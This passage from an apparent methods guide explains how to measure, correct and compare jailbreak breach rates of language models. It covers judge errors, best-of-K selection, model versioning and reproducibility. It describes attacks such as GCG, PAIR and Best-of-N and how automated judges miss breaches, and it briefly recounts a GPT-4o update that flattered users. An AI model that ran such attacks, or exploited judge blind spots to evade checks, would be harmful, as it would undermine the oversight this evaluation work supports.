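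At low breach rates, the specificity term is far larger than the sensitivity term, so extra human labels on safe responses help most. The bound for a clean run, however, depends on sensitivity. If the 80% sensitivity estimate came from catching 8 of 10 known breaches, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 44%, which would raise Model A's bound to 6.6%.

The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's errors differ between models. Suppose neither of two models ever breaches, but one explains its refusals at length, and the judge's specificity is 98% on the terse model and 94% on the wordy one. The judge would flag about six in 100 of the wordy model's responses as breaches. Correcting that rate with the terse model's specificity of 98%, and a sensitivity of 80%, gives the wordy model an estimated breach rate of 5.1%, although its true rate is zero.

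Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data, though on exam answers, not breaches. He measures judge quality by J, the denominator of the formula, because the correction divides any error in the measured sensitivity or specificity by J. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one shared correction to both models reversed the sign of the difference between them, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model. An alternative, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate for the model under test and uses the judge only to adjust it. It held up better in his simulations, but it needs human labels for every model.

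### How accurate judges are on safety labels

Several recent papers checked their judges against people and published enough data to calculate both error rates. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had members of the red team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, label 600 jailbreak attempts. Their judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content, and counts a breach only if all three scores pass their thresholds of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, checked 500 responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which tests how tense and language affect refusals, checked 270.

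| Study | Safe responses flagged | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) |

Judges can err in either direction. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were clear refusals followed by harmless related text, such as advice on prevention. Timm and colleagues' judge rarely raised false alarms but missed a third of the breaches in biology and 11% of those in cyberattacks.

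The last row differs from the published figures because the paper divides its errors by all 270 responses, which gives a false positive rate of 3.7% (10 errors) and a false negative rate of 9.6% (26 errors). The formula needs false positives divided by the number of safe responses, and false negatives divided by the number of breaches. The paper's precision of 94.4% implies about 75 safe responses and 195 breaches. Using 3.7% in the formula would correct for less than a third of the false positives.

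The way testers choose responses for labelling also affects the judge's measured sensitivity. For the two models that breached often, Timm and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged and not flagged. Of the 206 unflagged responses, 58 were real breaches. If the judge had flagged only a fifth of the responses in a full test and missed breaches at a similar rate among the rest, its sensitivity would be about 46%, rather than the 76% found in this sample. In a blind review of the 84 responses on which the judge and labeller disagreed, reviewers changed 18 of the human labels. They did not review the responses on which the two agreed, so any mistakes that the judge and labeller shared remain.

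Timm and colleagues checked 100 random responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely breached. The judge flagged none of the Claude responses and two of the GPT-5.5 responses, both wrongly. Because the 200 responses contained no breaches, the check could not measure how many the judge would miss on these models. The same is true of any run without breaches, so the tester has to use the judge's sensitivity measured on models that do breach, or mix known breaches into the sample.

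*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance. Its 6,642 human-labelled responses come from attacks on four open-weight models, and one judge had already flagged every response as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its text swaps the harmful and harmless percentages. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. The finding applies to the unusual responses that an attack selects by searching for a high score, but it may not hold for typical responses because the sample leaves out ordinary refusals.

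Borderline answers are hard for people to judge too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters examined 240 responses, weighted toward those where automatic judges disagreed, and found only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of these and Llama-Guard, a trained classifier, on 102. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) agreed with people on 95% to 96% of 100 responses, but its task was easier because it only compared each response with a written summary of the expected unsafe answer.

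Similar totals don't show that a judge is accurate. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people labelled 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150, and describes the two as closely consistent. With those totals, GPT-4o and the human labellers could have disagreed on as few as 14 responses or as many as 286.

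### Picking the highest-scoring of K responses

Many attacks collect K responses per request and keep the one with the highest judge score, which also selects for the judge's false alarms. If a judge flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 safe responses is 39.5%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate from the formula for repeated attempts. At Timm and colleagues' rate of 2.3%, it is about 68%. Missed breaches matter less as K grows, because the judge needs to catch only one. If three of the K responses are real breaches, a judge with 80% sensitivity and independent errors misses all three less than 1% of the time. A large K therefore biases the measured breach rate upwards. The bias is smaller if false alarms cluster on a few requests, such as those whose refusals always discuss the topic.

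*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how judge errors affect the measured breach rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the text, up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison, it had the highest raw breach rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real breach. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses before counting a success. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them made the same mistake.

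When breaches are rare, a person can read the winning response for each flagged case. For Model B that means reading four responses. Checking for missed breaches takes more work because it requires reading a sample of the unflagged responses.

### What to disclose about the judge

A report should name the judge's exact version and settings and print its prompt, rubric or keyword list. Accuracy checks on one version don't carry over to a different model using the same rubric. The report should also give the threshold and say how the tester handled unusable labels. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as "false". If the empty labels fell mostly on harmful answers, the published rate is too low.

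A report should give the judge's agreement with human labellers as four counts (breaches caught, breaches missed, safe responses passed and safe responses flagged), because a single percentage can hide a useless judge. A judge that labels everything safe would agree with people on 96 of Model B's 100 responses if all four breaches are real, while catching none of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0 for that judge, but kappa alone doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity that the formula needs. The report should also state who labelled the responses, how the tester chose them, and whether the labellers could see the judge's verdicts.

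A report should also disclose whether the judge guided the attack or chose which response to score. An attack that searches for a high score may find responses that trigger the judge but aren't harmful, so a separate judge should make the final decision where possible.

A paper should report the raw rate beside any corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports both. It counts the violations that a program can verify, applies the correction only to the cases left to the judge, and treats the corrected rate as a check on its main result.

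## Naming the tested model and publishing the means to rerun the test

Nobody can check Model A's 0% breach rate without knowing which system was tested. A real comparison would use product names, but these identify a system less precisely than they seem to. To rerun the test, a second tester also needs the cases, settings and labels from the first.

### What a product name covers

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers as part of a larger system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the system's parts: the weights (the numbers that training produced), system prompts, any search system that supplies documents, misuse filters, decoding settings, and serving software and hardware. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's name. In ordinary software, a vulnerability notice lists the affected versions, and an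 audit can cite a file's hash, a short string that is computed from the file and changes if the file does.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, all under the same name. In late April 2025 another update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its account gives no breach rates, so it doesn't show how much the update would have changed the results of a safety test. OpenAI's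 own offline tests had generally looked good, so rerunning a fixed set of cases might have missed the change too.

A dated version name identifies the model more precisely, but not the software and servers that run it. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic has said that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. He was writing about a faulty upgrade of the serving software, which degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes another fault from the same weeks, which sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was 0.18%, and on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004%. Two people testing Claude Sonnet 4 in the same hour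 could therefore have tested different set-ups, depending on which company's service they used.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They flagged a change when those probabilities shifted far more than usual for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software, or show whether a model became more or less likely to refuse. They also could not confirm the changes, because the two providers that replied would not give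 details.

### Compressed copies and the date in the prompt

Open weights identify the model a tester started from, but not the copy they ran. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared small chat models in their original form with quantised copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. In a different test, where Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B's breach rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after quantisation.

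"4-bit" is not a sufficient description either. Quantizing with the program llama.cpp, in a format that averages about 5 bits per weight, did not significantly change either model's rate. A check on general ability won't reveal a change in refusals. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B lost little accuracy on medical questions at 4 bits, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

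The date in the system prompt is easy to overlook. Many open models come with a chat template, code that arranges a conversation into the model's input, and some templates insert today's date into the system prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, collected 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B with the date fixed at 26 April 2026. Rerunning them with that date reproduced all 786 responses exactly. With eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% of the prompts still succeeded.

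The 786 prompts were chosen because they had worked on 26 April, so changing the date could only remove successes. Prompts that failed in April but would have worked in June were left out. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model was unusually weak on 26 April. The researchers also tested prompts they had not selected by outcome, 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and no plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate. So there is clearer evidence that the date affects which attacks work than that it affects the overall rate. Still, none of the eleven evaluation programs they examined fixes the date by default.

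A complete record of the system behind Model A's 0% might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version dated 1 September 2026; for open weights, a hash of the file |
| Provider and route | The developer's own programming interface |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit; for a compressed copy, the tool and format; "not disclosed" if the provider won't give it |
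| System prompt | The full text, including any date in it |
| Tools and scaffold | None; for an agent, the program that runs it, its version and its step limit |
| Safety filters | Input filter on, output filter off |
| Test dates | First request 14 September 2026, last request 15 September 2026 |

Reporting the scaffold and filters can matter as much as reporting the model version. Claude Opus 5's browser result, for example, fell from 3.7% to 0% when Anthropic added protective software.

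### What a reproducibility set contains

The term "reproducibility set" has no settled definition, and researchers use "reproduce" in several senses. Zahran and colleagues use the strictest, counting a jailbreak as reproduced when the same prompt gave an identical response. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses the word for rebuilding an attack, and rebuilt 30 published attacks. Official code existed for 22 of them, but the other eight had to be reconstructed from the text of their papers.

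It helps to separate three exercises by what they can check:

- **Rerunning the analysis** means recalculating the published rate from the saved labels. The answer should match exactly, and a mismatch reveals an arithmetic error or an undisclosed rule for dropping trials.
- **Rerunning the test** means sending the same cases to the same system and judging the new responses. It checks the rate on the fixed set of cases, and the result can differ through luck or because the system has changed.
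- **Repeating the test on new cases** checks the generalized rate. A different result here doesn't mean that the first tester made a mistake, since the first set of cases may simply have been easier to resist.

These exercises need different materials:

| Item | What to publish | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The exact text of every prompt, each with an identifier | Sending the same requests |
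| Sampling rule | The pool of cases, how the tester chose from it, and when testing stopped | Drawing new cases of the same kind |
| Settings | Decoding settings, attempt budget and the system record above | Matching the conditions |
| Judge | Exact version, instructions and threshold | Labelling new responses the same way |
| Code | The exact version of the test code and its libraries | Running the same steps and finding bugs |
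| Raw outputs | Every response in full, including errors and crashes | Applying a better judge later |
| Per-trial labels | One row per response, with case, run number and label | Recalculating the rate and its interval |

Raw outputs are the only item that nobody can recreate once a provider has withdrawn or changed a model. The judge may also be a hosted model that changes, and saved responses let a later tester measure how much its labels have shifted. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing records of individual attempts because such records make existing rates easier to interpret. For Model A, the label file would have only 100 rows, but it would show whether the 100 trials were 100 cases or 20 cases run five times each.

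### What a fixed seed guarantees

A computer's random choices come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, but it gives the same text only if the model also assigns the same probabilities at every step.

The phishing request from the section on decoding shows how the same seed can give different responses. At temperature 1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "I" below 0.70, "Sorry" from 0.70 to 0.90, "Sure" from 0.90 to 0.98 and "Subject" above 0.98. If the seed produces 0.9001, the program picks "Sure" and begins a breach. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 20% to 20.02% on another server, the boundary moves to 0.9002, and the same draw picks "Sorry". Rounding differences are usually smaller than this, but a response contains hundreds of draws.

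Testers can repeat a run exactly on their own machine if the weights, software and batch size are all fixed. On a hosted service they often can't, even at temperature zero. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times in total over two months, with a fixed seed and temperature zero. Each response carried a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind it. Each model name, including those for dated versions, produced between 37 and 223 different fingerprints.

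They rightly conclude that the fingerprint can't serve as a stable identifier. But the fingerprints don't establish that OpenAI's models behaved in 223 different ways, because the company does not document exactly what the code covers. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one of the same dated versions, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between June and December 2025, and Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints for it. The periods don't overlap, but the two results are consistent with a service that rotates requests among nearly equivalent servers.

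If a tester runs each case five times with the same seed on a deterministic set-up, the five responses are identical, so the effective sample size is only the number of cases. Each run needs its own seed, and the label file should record it.

### Rerunning part of a test

Suppose a second tester reruns all 100 of Model B's cases and finds five breaches where the first test found four. Two of the cases breached both times:

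| | Second run: breach | Second run: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First run: breach | 2 | 2 |
| First run: safe | 3 | 93 |

The two runs agree on 95 of 100 cases. As with judges, a single agreement percentage can mislead, so a report should publish all four counts. Here the counts show that the breach rate was steady, at 4% and then 5%, and that some cases are more prone to breaches than others. If every case had the same chance of a breach, two or more cases would breach in both runs only about 1% of the time.

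Two versions of a model can have similar breach rates even when the judge labels their responses to some prompts differently. When Kaya compared Llama-3.2-3B with an 8-bit copy, the judge's label changed on 10.1% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the breach rate moved by only 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance. At 4 bits, in the test with 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 prompts changed from breach to safe and 13 from safe to breach. A split that uneven would be extremely unlikely if compression made no difference.

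A tester who can't rerun every case should rerun all four of Model B's breaches plus a random 26 of its 96 safe cases. Rerunning only the breaches could lower the measured rate but not raise it, as with the jailbreaks that Zahran and colleagues collected. Each of the 26 safe cases stands for 96/26, or about 3.7 cases. If two of the four breaches recur and one of the 26 safe cases produces a breach, the estimated rate is (2 + 3.7)/100, or 5.7%. The tester should choose the 26 safe cases before sending any requests. Kaya used the same idea to reduce human labelling, by checking every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently and a random sample of the rest.

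If the second test uses new cases, the question is whether two rates could come from the same true rate. The earlier argument about two runs of 100 trials, in which each breach was equally likely to fall in either run, extends to runs of different sizes. If the first test had no breaches in n trials and the second had c breaches in m trials, each breach had a chance of about m/(n + m) of falling in the second, so

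$$P(\text{all } c \text{ breaches fall in the second test}) \approx \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^{c}$$

For Model A's 0 of 100, different second results give:

| Second test | Chance of this split if the true rate is the same |
|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 12.5% |
| 5 of 100 | 3.1% |
| 3 of 50 | 3.7% |
| 30 of 1,000 | 5.7% |

In the last row, 30 breaches in 1,000 trials put the breach rate close to 3%. A model with a 3% rate would produce no breaches in 100 trials about 5% of the time, so the first tester's result could be luck, but the larger test should replace it.

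Agreement between two tests is weak evidence when the second is small. No breaches in 20 new cases is consistent with Model A's 0% breach rate, but also with a true rate of 14%.

When two results conflict, the cause is often unclear. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the first claim may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the provider may have changed the system under the same name. Providers could partly remedy this by signing each response with a hardware-backed proof of which configuration produced it, but they lack the infrastructure to do this at scale. A cheaper remedy needs only an interface that returns token probabilities. The first tester can save the probabilities for a fixed short prompt on the day of the test, and a later tester can compare them with new ones. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly monitoring at $0.14 a year for one endpoint, although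 fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

### The May 2026 paper on unstable rates

The best-known numbers from Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), three researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, belong to a hypothetical example in the abstract, in which a jailbreak prompt works in 5 of 10 attempts although the published attack success rate is 80%. No experiment in the paper produces either figure. The 80% is for a closed commercial model behind a guardrail, but the study attacked only open-weight models.

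The two numbers would not conflict even if someone had measured them. Five in ten is the success rate of one prompt over repeated attempts, and 80% is the share of prompts that worked. If every prompt worked half the time, an attack with two tries per prompt would succeed on 75% of prompts, and one with three tries on 88%.

The experiments ran four attacks on five models and changed several settings, including how many times the judge had to label a response harmful before it counted as a breach. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts instead of one lowered the breach rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, including a drop from 96% to 80% for PAIR. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared, because the judge then gave the same verdict every time. This instability came from the judge, so it is little evidence of whether a jailbreak prompt works again on the model.

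A judge that flags a truly harmful response 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so a unanimity rule also throws out real breaches. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore go too far in reading the drop as proof that single-verdict rates are inflated. The rule measures whether a prompt works dependably, which matters to an attacker, but a defender has a problem as soon as one harmful response gets through.

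The size of the study is also unclear. One passage mentions 10 prompts, and another gives 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each, or 5,000 results. Almost all the rates in the paper are even percentages, which fits 10 prompts with five seeds each, or 50 results. If there were 50 results, the 80% rate for PAIR has a Wilson interval from 67% to 89%, without allowing for correlation between seeds.

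The paper's reporting checklist is still useful. It includes the judge's temperature, the number of verdicts required, the number of consecutive successes required while building the attack, and confidence intervals. It treats the tested model's temperature and the seed as optional, although they changed rates by as much as 18 and 20 points in most of the paper's tests. The study is too small to show that those are safe to leave out.

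### When publishing the test would do harm

Full disclosure can make dangerous material public, and a published test becomes less informative as developers adapt to it. If a developer trains a model to refuse 100 published prompts, the breach rate on those prompts may fall to zero while the rate on other requests hardly changes. Researchers call it contamination when test material ends up in training data, whether by accident or design.

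*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of one attack, GCG, on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, published its attack prompts. It attributes the drop to likely safety patches. The drop applies to those stored prompts, and an attacker who ran GCG again to find new ones might have done better. The benchmark's leaderboard records the date of each evaluation, so readers can tell which results came before the release.

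The simplest compromise is to withhold only the dangerous part. Printing a request for a phishing email is usually harmless, but printing a working answer to a request about poisons is not. Zahran and colleagues keep the harmful responses from their jailbreak study in access-restricted storage. Others can repeat the test but can't check the original labels against those responses. Kaya publishes code, labels and identifiers that point to prompts in existing datasets. This works well when readers can get the prompts elsewhere, but identifiers for a private set would be useless to them.

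Hashes let testers commit to a private set without revealing it. The tester publishes the hash of the case file with the results. An auditor who is later shown the file can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has swapped the cases. Hashing prompts one at a time is riskier, because anyone with a list of likely prompts can hash each one and look for matches. Adding a secret random string to each prompt before hashing prevents this. A hash does not show whether the prompts are good, however. Chouldechova and colleagues could spot the question about dating apps among the supposedly harmful prompts only because the set was public.

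Controlled access lets vetted researchers read the cases under an agreement, so that someone other than the tester can judge whether they are sensible. It is slower and depends on whom the tester admits. Sending even a private test set to a hosted model places it in the provider's logs. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a developer that wanted to look good could use those logs to learn what a verifier tests.

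The remaining option is to publish part of the test set and hide the rest. The industry consortium MLCommons does this with its safety benchmark AILuminate, which has public practice prompts and a hidden set for official scores. Reporting the breach rate on both parts can also reveal contamination. If a model breaches on 1% of public cases and 6% of hidden ones, its developer has probably trained on the public cases.

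That inference is sound only if the tester split one pool of cases at random. JailbreakBench mixes newly written requests with requests from older public sets. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 58% of the new requests and 83% of those from AdvBench. Contamination would have lowered the rate on the older, public requests, so the gap more likely reflects what the requests ask for. With a random split, the two halves have the same expected rate on the day of publication, so a gap that opens later is evidence that publication caused it.

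## When two models' rates can be compared

Model A breached on none of the 100 cases and Model B on four. To find out whether Model B would also do worse on other cases like these, the tester needs a statistical test of the gap and a check that the two rates measure the same thing.

### Testing a gap of four breaches

Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split this lopsided would occur if the two models had the same true breach rate. Each of the four breaches would then be equally likely to come from either model. All four would come from Model B 6.1% of the time and from Model A another 6.1%, so the p-value is about 0.12. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05.

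Fisher's test treats the responses as two unrelated groups. Here both models received the same 100 cases, so McNemar's test fits better. It excludes the cases on which both models had the same outcome and tests whether breaches in the rest are equally likely to come from either model. Models A and B had the same outcome on 96 cases, and only Model B breached on the other four. If either model were equally likely to be the one that breached, all four breaches would come from the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, so p is 0.125.

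An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. Newcombe's method builds one from the Wilson intervals of the two models. If p, l and u are a model's measured rate and its lower and upper Wilson limits,

$$\text{lower} = (p_B-p_A) - \sqrt{(p_B-l_B)^2+(u_A-p_A)^2}, \qquad \text{upper} = (p_B-p_A) + \sqrt{(u_B-p_B)^2+(p_A-l_A)^2}$$

Model A's Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7% and Model B's is 1.6% to 9.8%. The interval for the difference (B minus A) is −0.4 to +9.8 percentage points, so Model B's breach rate could be slightly lower than Model A's or nearly ten points higher.

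| Model B's breaches, with none by Model A | McNemar p | Fisher p | Newcombe interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.121 | −0.4 to +9.8 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | +0.3 to +11.2 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.029 | +1.1 to +12.5 |

If Model A never breaches, Model B needs six breaches for p to fall below 0.05. At five breaches, Newcombe's interval excludes zero, but neither exact test gives p below 0.05. The interval is an approximation, and the exact tests are conservative with so few events. A tester who picks the method after seeing five breaches can therefore choose whether the difference counts as significant.

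### Overlapping intervals and "no significant difference"

Two models' breach rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap is too strict. With six breaches, Model B's Wilson interval is 2.8% to 12.5%, which overlaps Model A's 0% to 3.7%, yet the difference is significant under both exact tests.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two margins of error together, while the margin of error of a difference between independent rates is only the square root of the sum of their squares. If two independent rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a test at the 5% level needs a gap of only 2.77. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore amounts to requiring a p-value of about 0.006. *Don't Pass@k*,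 a 2025 paper on scoring language models at competition mathematics, lets models with overlapping intervals share a rank. This is cautious, but it hides some real differences.

Finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally safe. Suppose Model A's true breach rate is zero and Model B's is 4%. With 100 cases per model, Model B would reach the six breaches needed for a significant difference in only about 21% of tests. Using about 200 cases per model would raise that chance to roughly 80%.

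To claim that two models are equally safe, a tester has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and show that the whole interval for the difference in breach rates lies inside it. A hundred cases per model without a breach are too few for that margin, because Newcombe's interval then runs from −3.7 to +3.7 points. Each model would need 189 cases without a breach to bring the interval within 2 points.

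### Pairing the cases

Sending the same cases to both models helps most when some cases are hard for every model. Suppose Model C breaches on 30 of 100 cases and Model D on 40, with 28 cases where both breach. Fisher's test doesn't account for this overlap and gives a p-value of about 0.18. McNemar's test uses only the 14 cases where one model breached and the other didn't (12 for Model D, 2 for Model C) and gives 0.013. Pairing doesn't help with Models A and B, because one of them never breached and so they have no breaches in common.

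A reader can run the paired test only if the tester published the label for every case, not just the totals. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which audits commercial models for links to scam sites, ran McNemar's test on pairs of models that had received the same prompts. It drew an arrow from one model to another wherever the difference was significant, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top as the safest.

McNemar's test takes one label per case. That suits *Safety Game* (2025), a method for choosing safer answers from a fixed set, because its choices are deterministic and the only uncertainty comes from the number of questions. If the tester samples several responses per case, it is better to use the difference between the two models' breach rates on each case. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), three models answered each of ten prompts at least 240 times. The paper's pooled comparison uses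 a paired test on ten differences, one per prompt, because ten prompts do not give 2,460 independent observations.

Another option is a paired bootstrap, which uses the same random draw of cases for both models. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares two detectors of harmful text this way, with 10,000 draws on each test set. The method is unreliable when breaches are rare. For Models A and B, it gives an interval of 1 to 8 points for the difference, which looks significant, although the exact tests give p of about 0.12. This happens because the bootstrap interval for Model A has zero width.

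### Comparing many models

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe and each pair were tested with a 5% false alarm rate, about two pairs on average would differ significantly by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level among the tests, so each of the 45 needs a p-value of at most 0.0011. A model then needs 11 breaches, instead of six, to differ significantly from a model with none. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. If the tester decides beforehand to compare nine models with a single reference model, there are only nine tests, and a model needs nine breaches to differ significantly from a reference with none.

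Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies it to McNemar tests between language models. The procedure suits a first search for differences, but a claim that one named model is safer than another needs one of the two stricter methods.

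Leaving out the correction for multiple comparisons can change which differences count as significant. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* states that it made no such correction. On a prompt about payroll deductions, two of its models had breach rates of 4.1% and 9.3%, with a p-value of 0.016. That difference is not significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction for ten prompts. The third model's rate on the same prompt was 70.7%, and its difference from the other two would remain significant after either correction. *Think Before You Code* (2026), on prompting models to write code more safely, called a difference significant only if the p-value passed Holm's correction and the paired interval excluded zero. Of its 288 comparisons, 258 met both conditions.

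### How certain a leaderboard's order is

When models are ranked, each rank needs its own interval. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build these intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction. For each model, they count how many others significantly beat it and how many it significantly beats. In a table of ten, a model that significantly loses to two others and beats three could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

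Breach rates in a safety table can be too close to rank the models. If ten models each breach between zero and five times on the same 100 cases, no pair differs significantly, even before correcting for multiple comparisons, and every model's rank interval runs from first to tenth. Larger score gaps don't guarantee a clear order either. In a 2026 contest on detecting hallucinations by image-reading models, the top team in English had a 95% rank interval from 1 to 10.

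The bootstrap, a popular way to get rank intervals, is also unreliable when models are tied. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when all the models differed but only 66% when some were tied. Their own method stayed at 98% or above in both cases. Models with true breach rates close to zero are practically tied, so this weakness matters for safety leaderboards.

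How models rank also depends on what the tester treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini reanalysed 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers as separate observations gave every model a single clear rank. Treating the 57 subjects as the sample, which supports claims about new subjects, left the ranking so uncertain that three models could each be fourth. In a safety test, kinds of harm take the place of subjects, so two models may differ clearly on the harms tested and still be hard to rank on harms in general.

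With so many observations, even tiny gaps are statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest setting an indifference margin and testing whether one model beats another by more than, for example, 2 points. If the test doesn't show this, the models aren't necessarily equivalent, for the reason given above about models with no recorded breaches.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did not publish each system's results for each kind of harm in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* because they could not give proper margins of error. They had 24 requests per kind of harm, and their automatic judge made more errors than their target allowed. If each request counts as one trial, a system that never breached would differ significantly from another only if the other breached on at least six of the 24 requests, a gap of 25 percentage points.

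### When two rates measure comparable things

Two rates can differ significantly even when comparing them is not meaningful, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper. They liken a safety test to a medical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on a new one survive three years. The trial supports a claim about future patients only if the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Calling the new treatment "superior" also requires that three-year survival is the right thing to measure, given side effects and cost. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the result would be invalid however many patients had enrolled.

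In their terms, a breach rate estimates a quantity that a *probabilistic threat model* defines. This is the three-part specification from the first section: success criteria s, a distribution D of harmful goals, and conditions C. For a single response per goal, the quantity is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P);P)=1\,\big]$$

where L(P) is the system's response to the request P. A comparison is meaningful if it meets two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two quantities being estimated. *Measurement validity* means that the measured rates are accurate estimates of them.

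Comparisons in jailbreak research often lack coherence. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG used the worst of 392 responses for the first and a single response for the second, which is like comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer version, in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using the suffixes it produces during its 500 search steps. Papers also compare rates across kinds of harm and conclude that a model is weaker on, for example, adult content than on crime. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets of requests, so one set may be much harder than the other. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what real users ask.

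Comparisons are often invalid because the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true breach rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, it catches 76% of breaches and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured breach rates are therefore 46% and 60%. With 200 cases per system, that gap would usually be statistically significant even though the systems are equally safe, and a larger test would make this false finding more likely.

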